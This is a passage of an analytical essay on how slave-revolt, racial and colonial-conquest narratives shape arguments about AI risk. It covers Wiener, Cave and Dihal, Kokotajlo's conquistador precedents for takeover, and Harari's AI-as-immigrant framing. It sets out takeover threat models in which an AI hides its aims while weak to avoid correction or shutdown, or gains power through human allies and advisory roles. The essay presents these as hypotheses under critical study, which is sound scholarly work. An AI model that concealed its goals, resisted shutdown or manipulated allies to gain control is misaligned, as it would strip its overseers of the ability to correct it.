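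The comparison between machines and slaves is also much older than racial slavery. Henrickson (2020), reviewing the essay collection *AI Narratives*, describes chapters that find artificial slaves in Homer and in medieval literature. Greeks did not choose their slaves by skin colour. Atlantic slavery did influence particular stories, especially Melville's.

Kanta Dihal's chapter in the same collection, *Enslaved Minds*, compares *R.U.R.*, Jo Walton's Thessaly novels and Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner*, in which manufactured people called replicants rebel, with the history of slave revolts. Dihal argues that throughout history, people lived in leisure by making an underclass work for them. Handing heavy labour to machines raised few moral problems, but handing over mental labour might require machines with minds. If human slaves were right to rebel, such machines might be too. Henrickson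 quotes Dihal's conclusion that the uprising narrative "is not about the technology itself" but reflects older accounts of people used as tools.

On this account, a revolt story can take the slave's side, as Higbie's union readers did. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* claims that the robot stories people remember since *R.U.R.* are "almost universally stories of slave revolts". That may be true, but audiences could love these stories because they enjoy seeing the oppressed fight back, so the plot's popularity can't show that they share a slaveholder's fear.

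### Wiener's intelligent slave

Wiener (1960) explicitly discusses slavery in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, one of the first technical warnings about AI. He adapted the paper from a lecture he had given in Chicago in December 1959. Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His remarks on slavery take up one paragraph and are easy to misread without the surrounding argument.

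Wiener first rejects the assumption that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Machines also act faster than people can understand what they are doing, so criticism may come long after it could have helped. Wiener then imagines a learning machine that controls nuclear weapons and was trained on a war game. If the game's rules for victory don't match what the country really wants, the machine could win by those rules while sacrificing the nation's survival.

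Wiener grants that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but says it is also self-contradictory. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful, but also obedient, and Wiener writes that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He thinks a clever Greek philosopher owned by a duller Roman must often have directed his master's actions instead of following his wishes. He concludes that as machines become more capable, the machine domination that Butler foresaw comes nearer.

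Wiener's Greek slave gets his way by being cleverer than his owner, without escaping or killing anyone. Wiener chose a cultivated slave from the ancient world, although his American audience had a more recent example in its own history. He may have been tactful or evasive, but his argument about slavery leaves race out.

Wiener's next examples involve no disobedience. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. A bottle factory set to maximise production bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concludes that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want.

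The Greek slave illustrates how intelligence undermines obedience, but the article's warnings about speed and mistaken purposes do not depend on him. The sentence about purposes is the part that later AI researchers such as Stuart Russell have quoted. Wiener had also compared machines with slaves in a 1950 book, in a passage that the blog Rough Type reprints. He called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", whatever feelings it might have. He was worried about human workers, who would have to compete with it on the same terms as slaves.

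### Why fictional AIs are white

If rebellious machines are slaves in disguise, we might expect film-makers to make them look Black. They seldom do. Cave and Dihal's *The Whiteness of AI* lists the Terminator, RoboCop, all the replicants in the *Blade Runner* films and Ava, the android who escapes in *Ex Machina*. White actors also supply the voices of bodiless AIs such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Cave and Dihal offer three explanations:

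1. White people create most of these images, and they treat whiteness as the human default.
2. White culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so a machine that has all three seems white too. A white audience, on this view, can't imagine Black machines surpassing it.
3. White machines make possible a white utopia, in which people live in comfort without needing people of colour even as servants.

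Cave and Dihal think the first explanation is insufficient, because white science-fiction writers have often given aliens the features of other races. An example is Ming the Merciless, the East Asian-looking emperor who became Flash Gordon's enemy in 1934. But other aliens look white, including Superman and Klaatu, the wise visitor played by a white Englishman in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. These cases make the first explanation stronger than Cave and Dihal suppose, though they also fit the second, since both characters are powerful.

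The utopia explanation, that robots appeal because they offer a world without Black people, is the least convincing. Rastus was a mechanical servant that its makers deliberately made Black, which is hard to square with that appeal. Tastes may have changed after the 1930s, but then the explanation needs a date and a reason for the change.

Quillette's *The White of the AI* criticizes the article's evidence. It counts only 39 images, 35 of them from two Google searches, and finds fewer than ten different robots among the second search's 18 results. It argues that white plastic no more suggests a race than a white bathtub does, and that the article leaves out counterexamples such as the androids in the television series *Westworld*.

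The complaint about the searches is fair, since they are far too small a sample to show how people generally picture AI. But the complaint about *Westworld* is mistaken, because Cave and Dihal do mention it as a recent exception. Quillette also brings up the number of Indian and Chinese engineers, which has no bearing on whom Hollywood casts.

The bathtub objection is harder to answer. In an experiment that Cave and Dihal cite, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured a humanoid robot to match the skin of white and Black people. Between 53% and 70% of participants assigned it the corresponding race, and 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". People can evidently see race in a robot coloured like skin, but the result doesn't show whether they see it in glossy white plastic.

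Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, accepts most of Cave and Dihal's case but thinks they treat whiteness as too uniform. Many real robots and voice assistants are in effect white women, patient and eager to help, while stock images mostly show brooding white men. Some white machines are childlike or failing, and others aren't symbolically white at all. Park reads the Terminator, who appears at night among red-eyed metal androids, as a "dark" figure, and the film as a story about savages overrunning a morally superior white humanity. Park suggests that stories of slave rebellion also reveal white people's fear of their own "monstrosity".

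Cave and Dihal replied that the variety of roles given to white machines supports their argument. They argued that white machines, like white people in Western film, can play anyone from hero to thug, while nonwhite machines get a few stereotyped parts. In *Ex Machina*, Ava talks her way to freedom, while the Asian android Kyoko is a mute servant and the Black android has no head. They also rejected Park's view of the Terminator. They read Arnold Schwarzenegger's muscles as a sign of the mind's conquest of the body, which white culture claims as its own achievement, and argued that the machine can complete its missions only because it passes as white.

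Three scholars who broadly agree about race interpreted the same muscles differently: one saw a dark savage, and the other two saw white self-mastery. Both interpretations are ingenious, but neither includes a way to find out which is correct, or whether audiences saw anything beyond the man's size.

### Enslaved people or a superior white self?

The disagreement about the Terminator is part of a larger one over what the feared machine represents. For Chude-Sokei it stands in for enslaved people, whereas in *The Whiteness of AI* it is a superior version of the white people who imagine it. These fears should work differently, because someone who fears slaves expects revenge from people he has wronged and considers beneath him, while someone who fears a superior version of himself expects to lose his place at the top.

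| | If the machine stands for enslaved people | If the machine is a superior white self |
|---|---|---|
| Fear should be greatest when | it does menial work and its owners mistreat it | it does professional work better than people |
| Those most afraid should be | people who feel guilty or nervous about those who serve them | people whose status rests on being clever |
| A Black face or voice should make it seem | more likely to turn violent | less capable of taking over |

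Psychologists could test the last row directly by giving people the same story about an AI system, varying only the system's face or voice, and asking separately how hostile it seems and how likely it would be to succeed. A video-game experiment that Cave and Dihal cite already provides some evidence about hostility. Participants had to shoot only armed targets, and they showed much the same bias against robots coloured to look Black as they did against Black people. This shows that people can transfer a racial sense of threat to a machine. However, the experiment measured split-second decisions to shoot, which are very different from a belief that AI will take over the world.

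Both interpretations could be right about a single film. Cave and Dihal say that *Blade Runner* takes its plot from slave rebellions but makes the rebels white so that they will be worthy adversaries. Dihal, who worked on both interpretations, presumably sees no contradiction. But if a Black rebel and a white rebel would both support a racial interpretation, the rebel's colour can't be evidence for it. A better approach would be to compare the share of white actors among AI characters with the share in all other leading roles in films of the same years. If the shares are the same, ordinary Hollywood casting explains the whiteness of AI. If the share is clearly higher among AIs, and highest among the most intelligent ones, Cave and Dihal's second explanation gains considerable support.

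### Misalignment without resentment

In the modern argument about misalignment, a system with almost any aim has a reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not it minds being a servant. The revolt plot, by contrast, depends on a servant with feelings, a grievance and a wish to be free or to rule.

Gabriel Recchia makes a similar contrast in the last chapter of *AI Narratives*. Henrickson reports his finding that on-screen characters often use the word "control" when they refer to AI, but that films usually portray the loss of control as rebellion. Real systems fail by carrying out their instructions too literally. One tossed a pancake to keep it in the air as long as possible. That system resembles Wiener's broom and Melville's bell-ringer much more than it resembles Radius.

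One part of the modern argument does resemble a slaveholder's nightmare. An AI system that behaves well only while it is weak recalls the servants in Melville's epigraph, who plot while they serve. But a slave hides his intentions because he hates his condition, while an AI system would hide its aims so that nobody changed them or switched it off, even if its only goal were to make paperclips. This step in the argument still holds without the hatred, so it doesn't depend on the revolt plot.

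The plot could still affect how people respond to the danger. Someone who imagines a rebel may think first of stronger restraints, while someone who imagines the broom will think first about the instructions. Mayberry argues in an Arizona State University dissertation that anti-Black stories about robots influence robotics research and development. This is plausible for how robots look and the jobs companies design them to do. Extending the argument to AI risk would require finding a decision that safety researchers made differently because of such a story.

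The story may even make the warning easier to dismiss. In *R.U.R.*, the factory's manager laughs at the idea of a revolt and says it would be easier to make "bolts and screws" rebel. Anyone who thinks the danger is a revolt can likewise reassure themselves that machines have no feelings to hurt. That is a good reply to a story about resentment, but it doesn't address a machine that is indifferent to people and has the wrong aim.

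Dihal's moral question remains whatever one thinks of the history. If AI systems ever had interests of their own, the comparison with slavery would no longer be a metaphor, and the people who controlled them would need a moral as well as a commercial justification for doing so.

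## Colonial conquest as a model for AI takeover

Colonial conquest gives writers on AI a different plot from slave revolt. A small, better-equipped party arrives from outside, and the people who live there lose their land, their government and often their lives. Some of the earliest writers to imagine humanity being displaced lived in colonies or wrote about them, and several recent writers use conquest as a precedent for what a machine might do. Colonialism could therefore have entered the discourse as a setting, an example, or both.

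### Butler in New Zealand

Samuel Butler wrote "Darwin among the Machines" while farming sheep in Canterbury, New Zealand. The *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed it as a letter on 13 June 1863. In it he first predicted that machines would come to rule people, and he concluded that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against" the machines, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

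War was under way on the North Island, where fighting had resumed in Taranaki in May and British troops invaded the Waikato, a centre of Māori resistance, on 12 July. In Canterbury, the Crown had bought most of the land from the Ngāi Tahu people in 1848 for £2,000. Many settlers thought Māori were dying out and that nobody could prevent it. Darwin seemed to support this view, having written in *On the Origin of Species* that New Zealand's native species were "rapidly yielding" to plants and animals from Europe.

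Of the four levels of claim, the colonial setting of Butler's letter supports only co-occurrence. It is suggestive that Butler was profiting from one displacement when he imagined another, but he doesn't mention Māori in the letter. He compares people to domestic animals, and his machines come out of people's own workshops rather than arriving from overseas. Someone reading Darwin in Manchester, where there were far more machines, could have drawn the same conclusion.

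Butler worked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which is openly about colonialism, but not in the part based on the letter. The narrator escapes from a country hidden behind mountains, then plans a company to ship its inhabitants to Queensland's sugar plantations and convert them to Christianity. Butler was mocking the trade in Pacific Island labourers. The inhabitants destroyed their machines long ago, so the novel never treats the machines as colonisers.

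### Wells and the Tasmanians

H. G. Wells explicitly compared alien invasion to colonial conquest in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). In the first chapter, the narrator asks readers not to judge the Martians too harshly, because European immigrants had waged "a war of extermination" against the Tasmanians. Wells condemns that conquest, but he counts the Tasmanians among humanity's "inferior races" and so accepts the ranking that conquerors used to excuse it. He was also wrong that the Tasmanians had been wiped out, since Tasmanian Aboriginal people still live on the island.

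In 1920 Wells traced the idea for *The War of the Worlds* to a walk in Surrey, when his brother Frank wondered what would happen if beings from another planet dropped out of the sky. Wells wrote that they had perhaps been talking about the European discovery of Tasmania, but he had forgotten. Although his memory was uncertain, the case that colonial history influenced the idea is much stronger for Wells than for Butler, because the comparison with Tasmania appears in the book and Wells himself connected it with the book's origin.

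The Martians are living creatures, however, so extending the comparison to AI takes another step. The best-known essay on conquest and AI credits its basic idea to an online comment by a user called JoshuaFox and doesn't mention Wells.

### Three small armies

In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three campaigns from the early sixteenth century.

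| Campaign | European force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon at the landing | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | Fall of the capital, Tenochtitlan |
| Francisco Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The larger Inca Empire, during a civil war and an epidemic | Capture of the emperor, then Spanish dominance by 1572 |
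| Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Richer states, some with more cannon | Control of strategic ports |

Kokotajlo offers the conquistadors as counterexamples to the view that an AI would need godlike powers to overcome the rest of the world combined. In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said some people reason this way because an AI would start in a laboratory with hardly any resources.

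1. Each force had a tiny share of the resources in the region it attacked.
2. Its technology and strategy were better than its opponents', but not enormously better.
3. It knew little about the place when it started, and its leaders spent much of their time fighting other Europeans.
4. It won anyway, and quickly.
5. So a small AI could perhaps take over the world in "mildly favorable circumstances", with no need for anything like swarms of tiny robots.

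Kokotajlo says that the cases don't "prove anything about AI", and that he calls the conquistadors "successful" only because they got what they wanted.

Colonial historians long claimed that Europeans conquered other peoples because they had superior minds. Kokotajlo explains the conquistadors' success without ranking peoples. He asks us to imagine that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards also had more "strategic and diplomatic cunning". He attributes this cunning to practice, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century. He rejects the idea that so many brilliant commanders happened to be born in one corner of Europe.

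This explanation is a problem for step 5 because an AI would have no practice at conquest. Kokotajlo suggests only that greater intelligence might make up for this. None of his three cases supports that suggestion, because by his own account the conquistadors weren't more intelligent than the people they defeated.

Kokotajlo also oversimplifies some of the history. He writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, repelled Afonso's attack that year, and the Portuguese didn't secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. "Quickly" doesn't describe Peru either, where the Spaniards fought for forty years by Kokotajlo's own dates.

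### Disease and two edits

Readers objected that the essay had neglected disease. Matthew Barnett, a researcher, argued at length that smallpox and other Old World infections had destroyed the American empires, and that European weapons had mattered much less. He pointed out that Africans had immunity to those infections, and that Europeans mostly failed to conquer Africa until the late nineteenth century. Even the Inca civil war, which Pizarro exploited, began after an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir.

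Kokotajlo replied that if a small force beats a society 10,000 times its size after disease has removed 90% of that society's strength, the force has still beaten something 1,000 times its size, which is remarkable enough. Barnett answered that a society loses proportionally more strength than people. When nine people in ten die, nobody knows who is in command, and in his view there is hardly a civilisation left to conquer.

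Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed mainly about whether local rulers would have joined the Spaniards, or let them get close, without the epidemics. The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo, because Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and allied with the city-state of Tlaxcala before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, although the final siege came after it. Peru supports Barnett, because Pizarro arrived during the political turmoil that the epidemic had caused. Afonso had no help from disease, but he captured only ports rather than whole empires.

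Kokotajlo first conceded in part by adding a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later withdrew the caveat in a second note, saying that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims had been correct.

Kokotajlo's original essay had relied on Wikipedia, as he says in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He sensibly published predictions before he read the books, so that he couldn't fit the facts to his theory afterwards. But the first of the three books was William Prescott's history of the two conquests, from the 1840s. Prescott wrote before scientists understood infection and more than a century before historians took epidemics seriously as a cause of conquest, so his narrative is a poor test of Barnett's objection. Another of the books, Charles Mann's *1493*, is modern and discusses disease at length. Given the evidence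 from Peru, Kokotajlo should have kept the caveat.

### Tlaxcala's war

Native allies are a more serious problem for the idea that a tiny army beat an empire. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521, so Spaniards made up around 1% of the army that won. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone, and could reasonably have thought they were using Cortés. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant cited *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, on how native peoples looked for allies against one another.

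Kokotajlo accepts all this and builds his model on it. He said in the talk that "military takeover is a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you." In his model, each victory brings allies for the next battle. In the AI version, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

An AI takeover that relies on human allies is more believable than a war between humans and robots, but it is also easier to interrupt, because it fails if the allies refuse. The Tlaxcalans could not have known that the Spaniards would later break their treaties with them, but anyone an AI offers to help against a rival can read about Tlaxcala. Such knowledge has helped before. Dutch traders warned Japan's government about the American fleet that arrived in 1853, and Japan, which had followed events abroad for years, kept its independence.

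### Aztecs and guns

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses conquest for nearly the opposite purpose. In the chapter "We'd Lose", they argue that a superintelligence would attack with technology that people hadn't thought possible. In a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they write, "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns."

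Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls". We can't predict which numbers somebody will choose in a lottery, but we can predict that the ticket will lose. Similarly, they say nobody can predict how a superintelligence would beat us, but it's an easy call that it could. They use the Aztecs' defeat to show what it's like to lose to something one doesn't understand.

Kokotajlo's argument works only if the Spanish advantage was modest, but the line about guns requires an overwhelming one. Kokotajlo knows the history better. He said in his talk that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, that the Spaniards fought mostly with swords, and that many of them swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour because it was more comfortable and nearly as good. Guns frightened people at first, but they were a poor example of a weapon nobody could defend against.

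The chapter's argument doesn't depend on the Aztec example. Quirk describes another of its examples, in which someone teaches an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. It makes the same point about unimagined technology without involving a war. The questions on the book's *Resources for Chapter 6* page, such as how an AI could threaten people from inside a computer, are also about machines and physics.

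Barnett has returned to the argument, now as a founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers vague theory and many parables instead of evidence. They have a commercial interest in the answer, but their complaint is fair when applied to the line about guns.

### Miller's list

The economist James Miller collects precedents on a much larger scale. His essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* covers thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases from history and nature. The first is "power asymmetry and takeover", for which he has about fourteen precedents. Six are European colonial ventures:

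- the British settlement of Australia
- Cortés in Mexico
- Pizarro in Peru
- Portugal's trading empire
- the division of Africa among European states
- the East India Company

The rest include the Norman conquest of England, the Bolshevik seizure of power, the Manchu conquest of China, rats on oceanic islands and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him.

In Miller's account, Pizarro was able to use the Inca empire's own system of command because he had captured an emperor whose subjects were used to obeying orders from the centre. Miller concludes from the colonisation of Australia that human interests could become "as politically irrelevant as those of indigenous communities within colonial empires".

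The order of Miller's examples is unfortunate. He says that humans dominate "cognitively weaker" species and could become the weaker side of the same pattern, then turns in the next paragraph to Aboriginal Australians. He calls the British "technologically and organizationally stronger" but not more intelligent. But a reader may well infer from the order that Aboriginal people were cognitively weaker, as many Victorians did. The conquest analogy can then bring back a ranking of peoples that Miller's argument doesn't need. He could have prevented this by including Kokotajlo's remark about experience.

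### Possibility, likelihood and fear

A single precedent can refute the claim that something is impossible, so it doesn't matter that Kokotajlo chose a striking one. Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire is a good counterexample to the claim that no small group with only a modest advantage could ever take over a society thousands of times its size, provided the account includes his Tlaxcalan allies. But the conquest shows only that people have done this to other people in one region. It doesn't show that software could do it to the whole world, or whether an AI would want to.

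Estimating the likelihood of a takeover from colonial history requires counting failed expeditions as well as successful ones. When somebody asked Kokotajlo about failed conquistadors, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Adding Cortés and Pizarro gives two successes in eight to fourteen attempts, or about 14% to 25%. Kokotajlo could object that most of those parties never met an empire. If we count only the expeditions that did, the success rate rises to 100%, so the estimate depends heavily on which expeditions we count.

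One of the failed expeditions was led by Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cuba's governor had earlier sent with a force to arrest Cortés. Narváez took about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. Other places resisted Spain for generations. The last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697, and Spain never permanently subdued the Mapuche of southern Chile. Neither the Maya nor the Mapuche had a single emperor whom a few soldiers could kidnap. The most practical lesson of the comparison is probably that power is harder to seize when many people hold it separately.

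Miller's list can't show how often takeover attempts succeed, because he picked only cases where they did. Two of his conquerors, Caesar and Napoleon, eventually lost, but the list omits attempts that never succeeded. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a 2024 essay, does state the conditions its analogy assumes, including that alignment fails, that rival AIs emerge, that some of them expect to fall behind the others, and that none quickly gains an overwhelming lead. Each extra condition makes the scenario less likely. The last one also contradicts the line about Aztecs and guns.

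Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimates the risk from AI using a broader set of comparisons. These "reference classes" are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. They include the rise of new species, earlier inventions, governments and companies, and defective products, but not colonial conquest. The estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined. Freitas-Groff also estimates that AI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources. Freitas-Groff describes these estimates as rough starting points, and the ranges are wide enough that the results depend largely on which comparison is chosen.

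Conquests are also a biased sample of how unequal parties deal with each other. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues that well-tested models of war rarely predict that war is the normal outcome, even between parties with unequal power and different aims, because fighting harms both sides and both can usually do better with a bargain. The Spaniards' broken treaties suggest the reply that a bargain offers little protection when the other party expects to be strong enough to ignore it soon. That reply depends on how fast the stronger party is growing, which is easier for AI researchers to study than for historians.

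The analogy also arouses fear. Quirk approves of the attempt to put readers "into the headspace of Aztecs facing down guns", which fairly describes the line's purpose. People find it hard to imagine losing to something they can't picture, and a story helps. There's nothing wrong with that if other evidence supports the danger. But readers bring to the story what they know about massacre, slavery and smallpox, and they may mistake their alarm for evidence.

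### Heirs of the colonisers

A critic could say that the analogy lets the descendants of colonisers imagine themselves as the colonised. In 1990, the literary scholar Stephen Arata made a similar argument about late Victorian fiction. He found in it a fear of "reverse colonization", in which monsters did to Britain what Britain had done abroad. The fear contained some guilt, and Arata thought such stories could have criticised the empire but usually didn't.

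The "we" in "We'd Lose," from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, means everybody, including the more than a million people in Mexico who still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Yudkowsky and Soares ask them to imagine being in their ancestors' position. The analogy treats the conquest as a finished event available for comparison, although many Indigenous writers describe it as an end of their world that is still going on. In a review excerpted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), Grace Byron complains that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore racism as one of the reasons to oppose AI.

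The analogy can also hide who sent the expedition. Cuba's governor, Diego Velázquez, chose Cortés to lead it, had second thoughts, tried to recall him and then sent Narváez to arrest him. Velázquez lost control of an agent he had sent out, which resembles the AI warning more closely than the battle for Tenochtitlan does, and an AI company would be in his position. Kokotajlo mentions the quarrel only to show that the Spaniards were disunited. Readers who identify with the Aztecs are less likely to notice that they might work for a company in Velázquez's position.

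On the other reading, these writers use what happened to the Aztecs, the Inca and Aboriginal Australians as some of the best evidence available on how the strong treat the weak, and they don't pretend that progress came out of colonial violence. Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors "enslaved" whole regions. Miller says that Europeans treated African societies as raw material. Wells told British readers at the height of the empire that they had no right to complain about Martians. Scholars who want colonial history to inform thinking about technology can hardly object in principle to using it as evidence.

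Both readings can be true of the same text, since one is about why a comparison appeals and the other is about what it supports. But they suggest different things to look for. Someone who uses conquest as evidence should care whether the history is right and change the argument when it isn't. Kokotajlo did this at least in part, by accepting criticism, publishing predictions and reading more, even if he retracted too much. The line about guns looks more like decoration than evidence, and the complaint about borrowed victimhood is strongest there.

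Neither reading makes the conquest analogy a version of white crisis. Stoddard feared large numbers of poor migrants who would work for less, a fear that continues in comparisons of AI with immigrants. Cortés had few men and won through weapons, deceit and alliances. A white reader who fears an AI Cortés fears the kind of conquest that white people carried out and Stoddard admired.

### Coups and gorillas

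If the colonial cases support the argument in a way no other example could, the argument should be weaker without them. The obvious replacements are military coups and the human effect on gorillas. The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses gorillas as an example of a species whose survival now depends on the decisions of a more intelligent one.

| | Conquest | Coup | Humans and gorillas |
|---|---|---|---|
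| A small group defeats a much larger one | Yes, with local allies | Yes, from inside the state | No, humans far outnumber gorillas |
| The winner is more intelligent | No | No | Yes |
| The winner begins as an outsider | Yes | No | Yes |
| Records of failure allow a success rate | Only roughly | Yes | No |
| The losers can regain control | Sometimes, after generations | Often | No |

Coups are better for estimating likelihood, because scholars have counted the failures. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. An AI's chances could differ, because plotters usually command soldiers, know the country well, and tend to act when they expect to win. Coups still illustrate most of Kokotajlo's points about small groups, captured leaders and people who obey whoever seems to be in charge. But they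 lack an outsider who doesn't share the population's values, and their results are much less permanent than those of conquest.

The gorilla comparison represents a gap in intelligence much better than conquest does, and it avoids any hint that colonised peoples were less able than their conquerors. But it leaves out politics. Humans did not recruit one group of gorillas against another or break treaties with them, and they came to dominate gorillas far more slowly than Cortés conquered Mexico. Someone who knew only the gorilla comparison would expect people to be helpless against AI from the start, and would have no reason to worry about who might side with it.

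Replacing the colonial cases with coups and the gorilla comparison weakens the argument for catastrophe very little, since conquest bears mainly on its last step, in which people lose control. The argument would lose more detail than logical support. The East India Company is probably the hardest case to replace. It arrived in India to trade, and over about 150 years it acquired an army, the right to collect taxes and finally the government of much of the subcontinent, often with the help of local rulers and bankers who found it useful. A coup is too sudden to illustrate that kind of loss, and the gorilla comparison can't illustrate it either, because gorillas had no government to hand over.

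## Migration, demographic decline and rivalry with China

Migration, falling birth rates and the rise of China are current political worries. Ali thinks that a white crisis is under way and that it makes the transhumanist future seem urgent. This claim is easier to check than his account of the Crusades, because it concerns people who are still speaking and writing.

### When the alarm rises

If white crisis made AI risk seem urgent, alarm about AI should rise when white anxiety does. Ali's main signs of the current crisis, Brexit and Trump's first election, both date from 2016. Public warnings about AI were fairly subdued for several years after that and reached the front pages in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

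The wave of warnings in September 2026 also began with events inside AI companies. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces it largely to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies and governments to cooperate in pacing development. Franzen has no stake in making these warnings look well founded, since he is more afraid of people using AI to oppress others.

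A trigger explains why alarm rose in September and not in June, but not why the public was ready to listen, which Ali's argument could still partly explain. Party politics offers a rough test. Republicans worry far more than Democrats about immigration, so if racial anxiety drives the fear of AI, they should fear AI more too. In 2025, however, the Pew Research Center found that about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. This counts against the racial explanation, although Republicans had been the more worried party a few years earlier, and Pew's question wasn't about extinction.

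### AI as the immigrant

In January 2026 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos that every country would soon face "an immigration crisis". He said the immigrants would be millions of AIs that travel at the speed of light and need no visas. According to the transcript in Digital Watch Observatory's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari listed three complaints that people make about human immigrants: they take jobs, change the local culture and may be politically disloyal. He said he was "not sure that's true of all human immigrants", but that it would "definitely be true" of the AIs.

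Most of this resembles Stoddard's fear that migrants would undercut and then absorb white workers. Harari also includes the old worry about intermarriage, asking how people who dislike their child's immigrant boyfriend will feel about an AI one. But he expects benefits too, such as AI doctors and teachers, and he thinks AIs will outcompete workers by being better at the work, whereas Stoddard thought migrants would do so by being cheaper.

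Harari defends human migrants only weakly. "Not sure that's true of all" leaves open that it is true of most. He could have added that economists generally find immigration has little effect on the wages of native workers. But he was speaking to people who already worry about migrants, and telling them that by their own standards they should worry more about AI.

Harari's most serious concern is that the AIs will be loyal to a company or government overseas, probably in the United States or China. He also complains that Washington encourages other countries to shut out migrants but admit American AI. The comparison with migrants is least apt here, because migrants seldom arrive with instructions from a powerful owner. The East India Company would have been a better comparison, and it would have cast the AIs as colonisers. Harari's closing question, whether countries should let AIs own property,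 sue and run companies as legal persons, doesn't depend on the comparison with migration.

Of the four levels of claim, this reaches transmission, because Harari himself attributes the three complaints to people who are concerned about immigration. He got them from the present-day debate, and there is no sign that he took anything from Stoddard. The comparison did not produce his fear of AI, because he had already argued in a 2023 essay for the *Economist*, without mentioning immigrants, that a machine with a command of language threatened civilisation.

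Comparing AI to immigrants might still change how an audience reacts. The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) reports the passage on immigration, but its headline suggests that the reporter found other parts of the talk more newsworthy. An experimenter could give people the speech with and without the comparison, then ask them about AI and about migrants. The answers about migrants may matter more, since listeners could end up no more afraid of AI but more convinced that the three complaints about migrants are true.

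### AI instead of immigrants

At the same meeting, Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, presented AI as a reason to do without immigrants. He predicted "more than enough jobs" for each country's own citizens, especially those who have learned a trade. He found it hard to imagine why countries should have large-scale immigration, unless the immigrants had very specialised skills.

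Reporters disagreed about why Karp expects AI to end the need for large-scale immigration. Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026) attributes this to AI displacing so many jobs, whereas SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO says AI will eliminate the need for mass immigration* (2026) attributes it to so many jobs being available. The second explanation makes little sense alone, because a country with more jobs than workers usually has a reason to admit more workers. Karp also said that AI "will destroy humanities jobs", as Munis (2026) reported for *Fortune*, so he may expect displaced graduates to retrain for practical work that migrants would otherwise do.

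Cave and Dihal suggest that AI appeals to white people as a way to live without people of colour, even as servants. This doesn't convincingly explain film robots, but Karp's remark is better evidence for something like it, because he connects machines with needing fewer foreigners. Bernama's *Palantir Boss Says Ai Will Make Immigration Unnecessary* (2026) takes him to mean the labour markets of Western industrialised nations. But Karp spoke of citizens, and many citizens of those countries aren't white. He was also describing ordinary automation, not transhumans or an apocalypse.

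A shortage of workers could also explain the connection. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose populations age faster adopt more industrial robots, because middle-aged workers become scarce. A country without racial anxiety would have the same incentive to automate. Race is a possible explanation only when a country prefers machines to migrants who are willing to come, and even then voters may have other reasons, such as the cost of housing.

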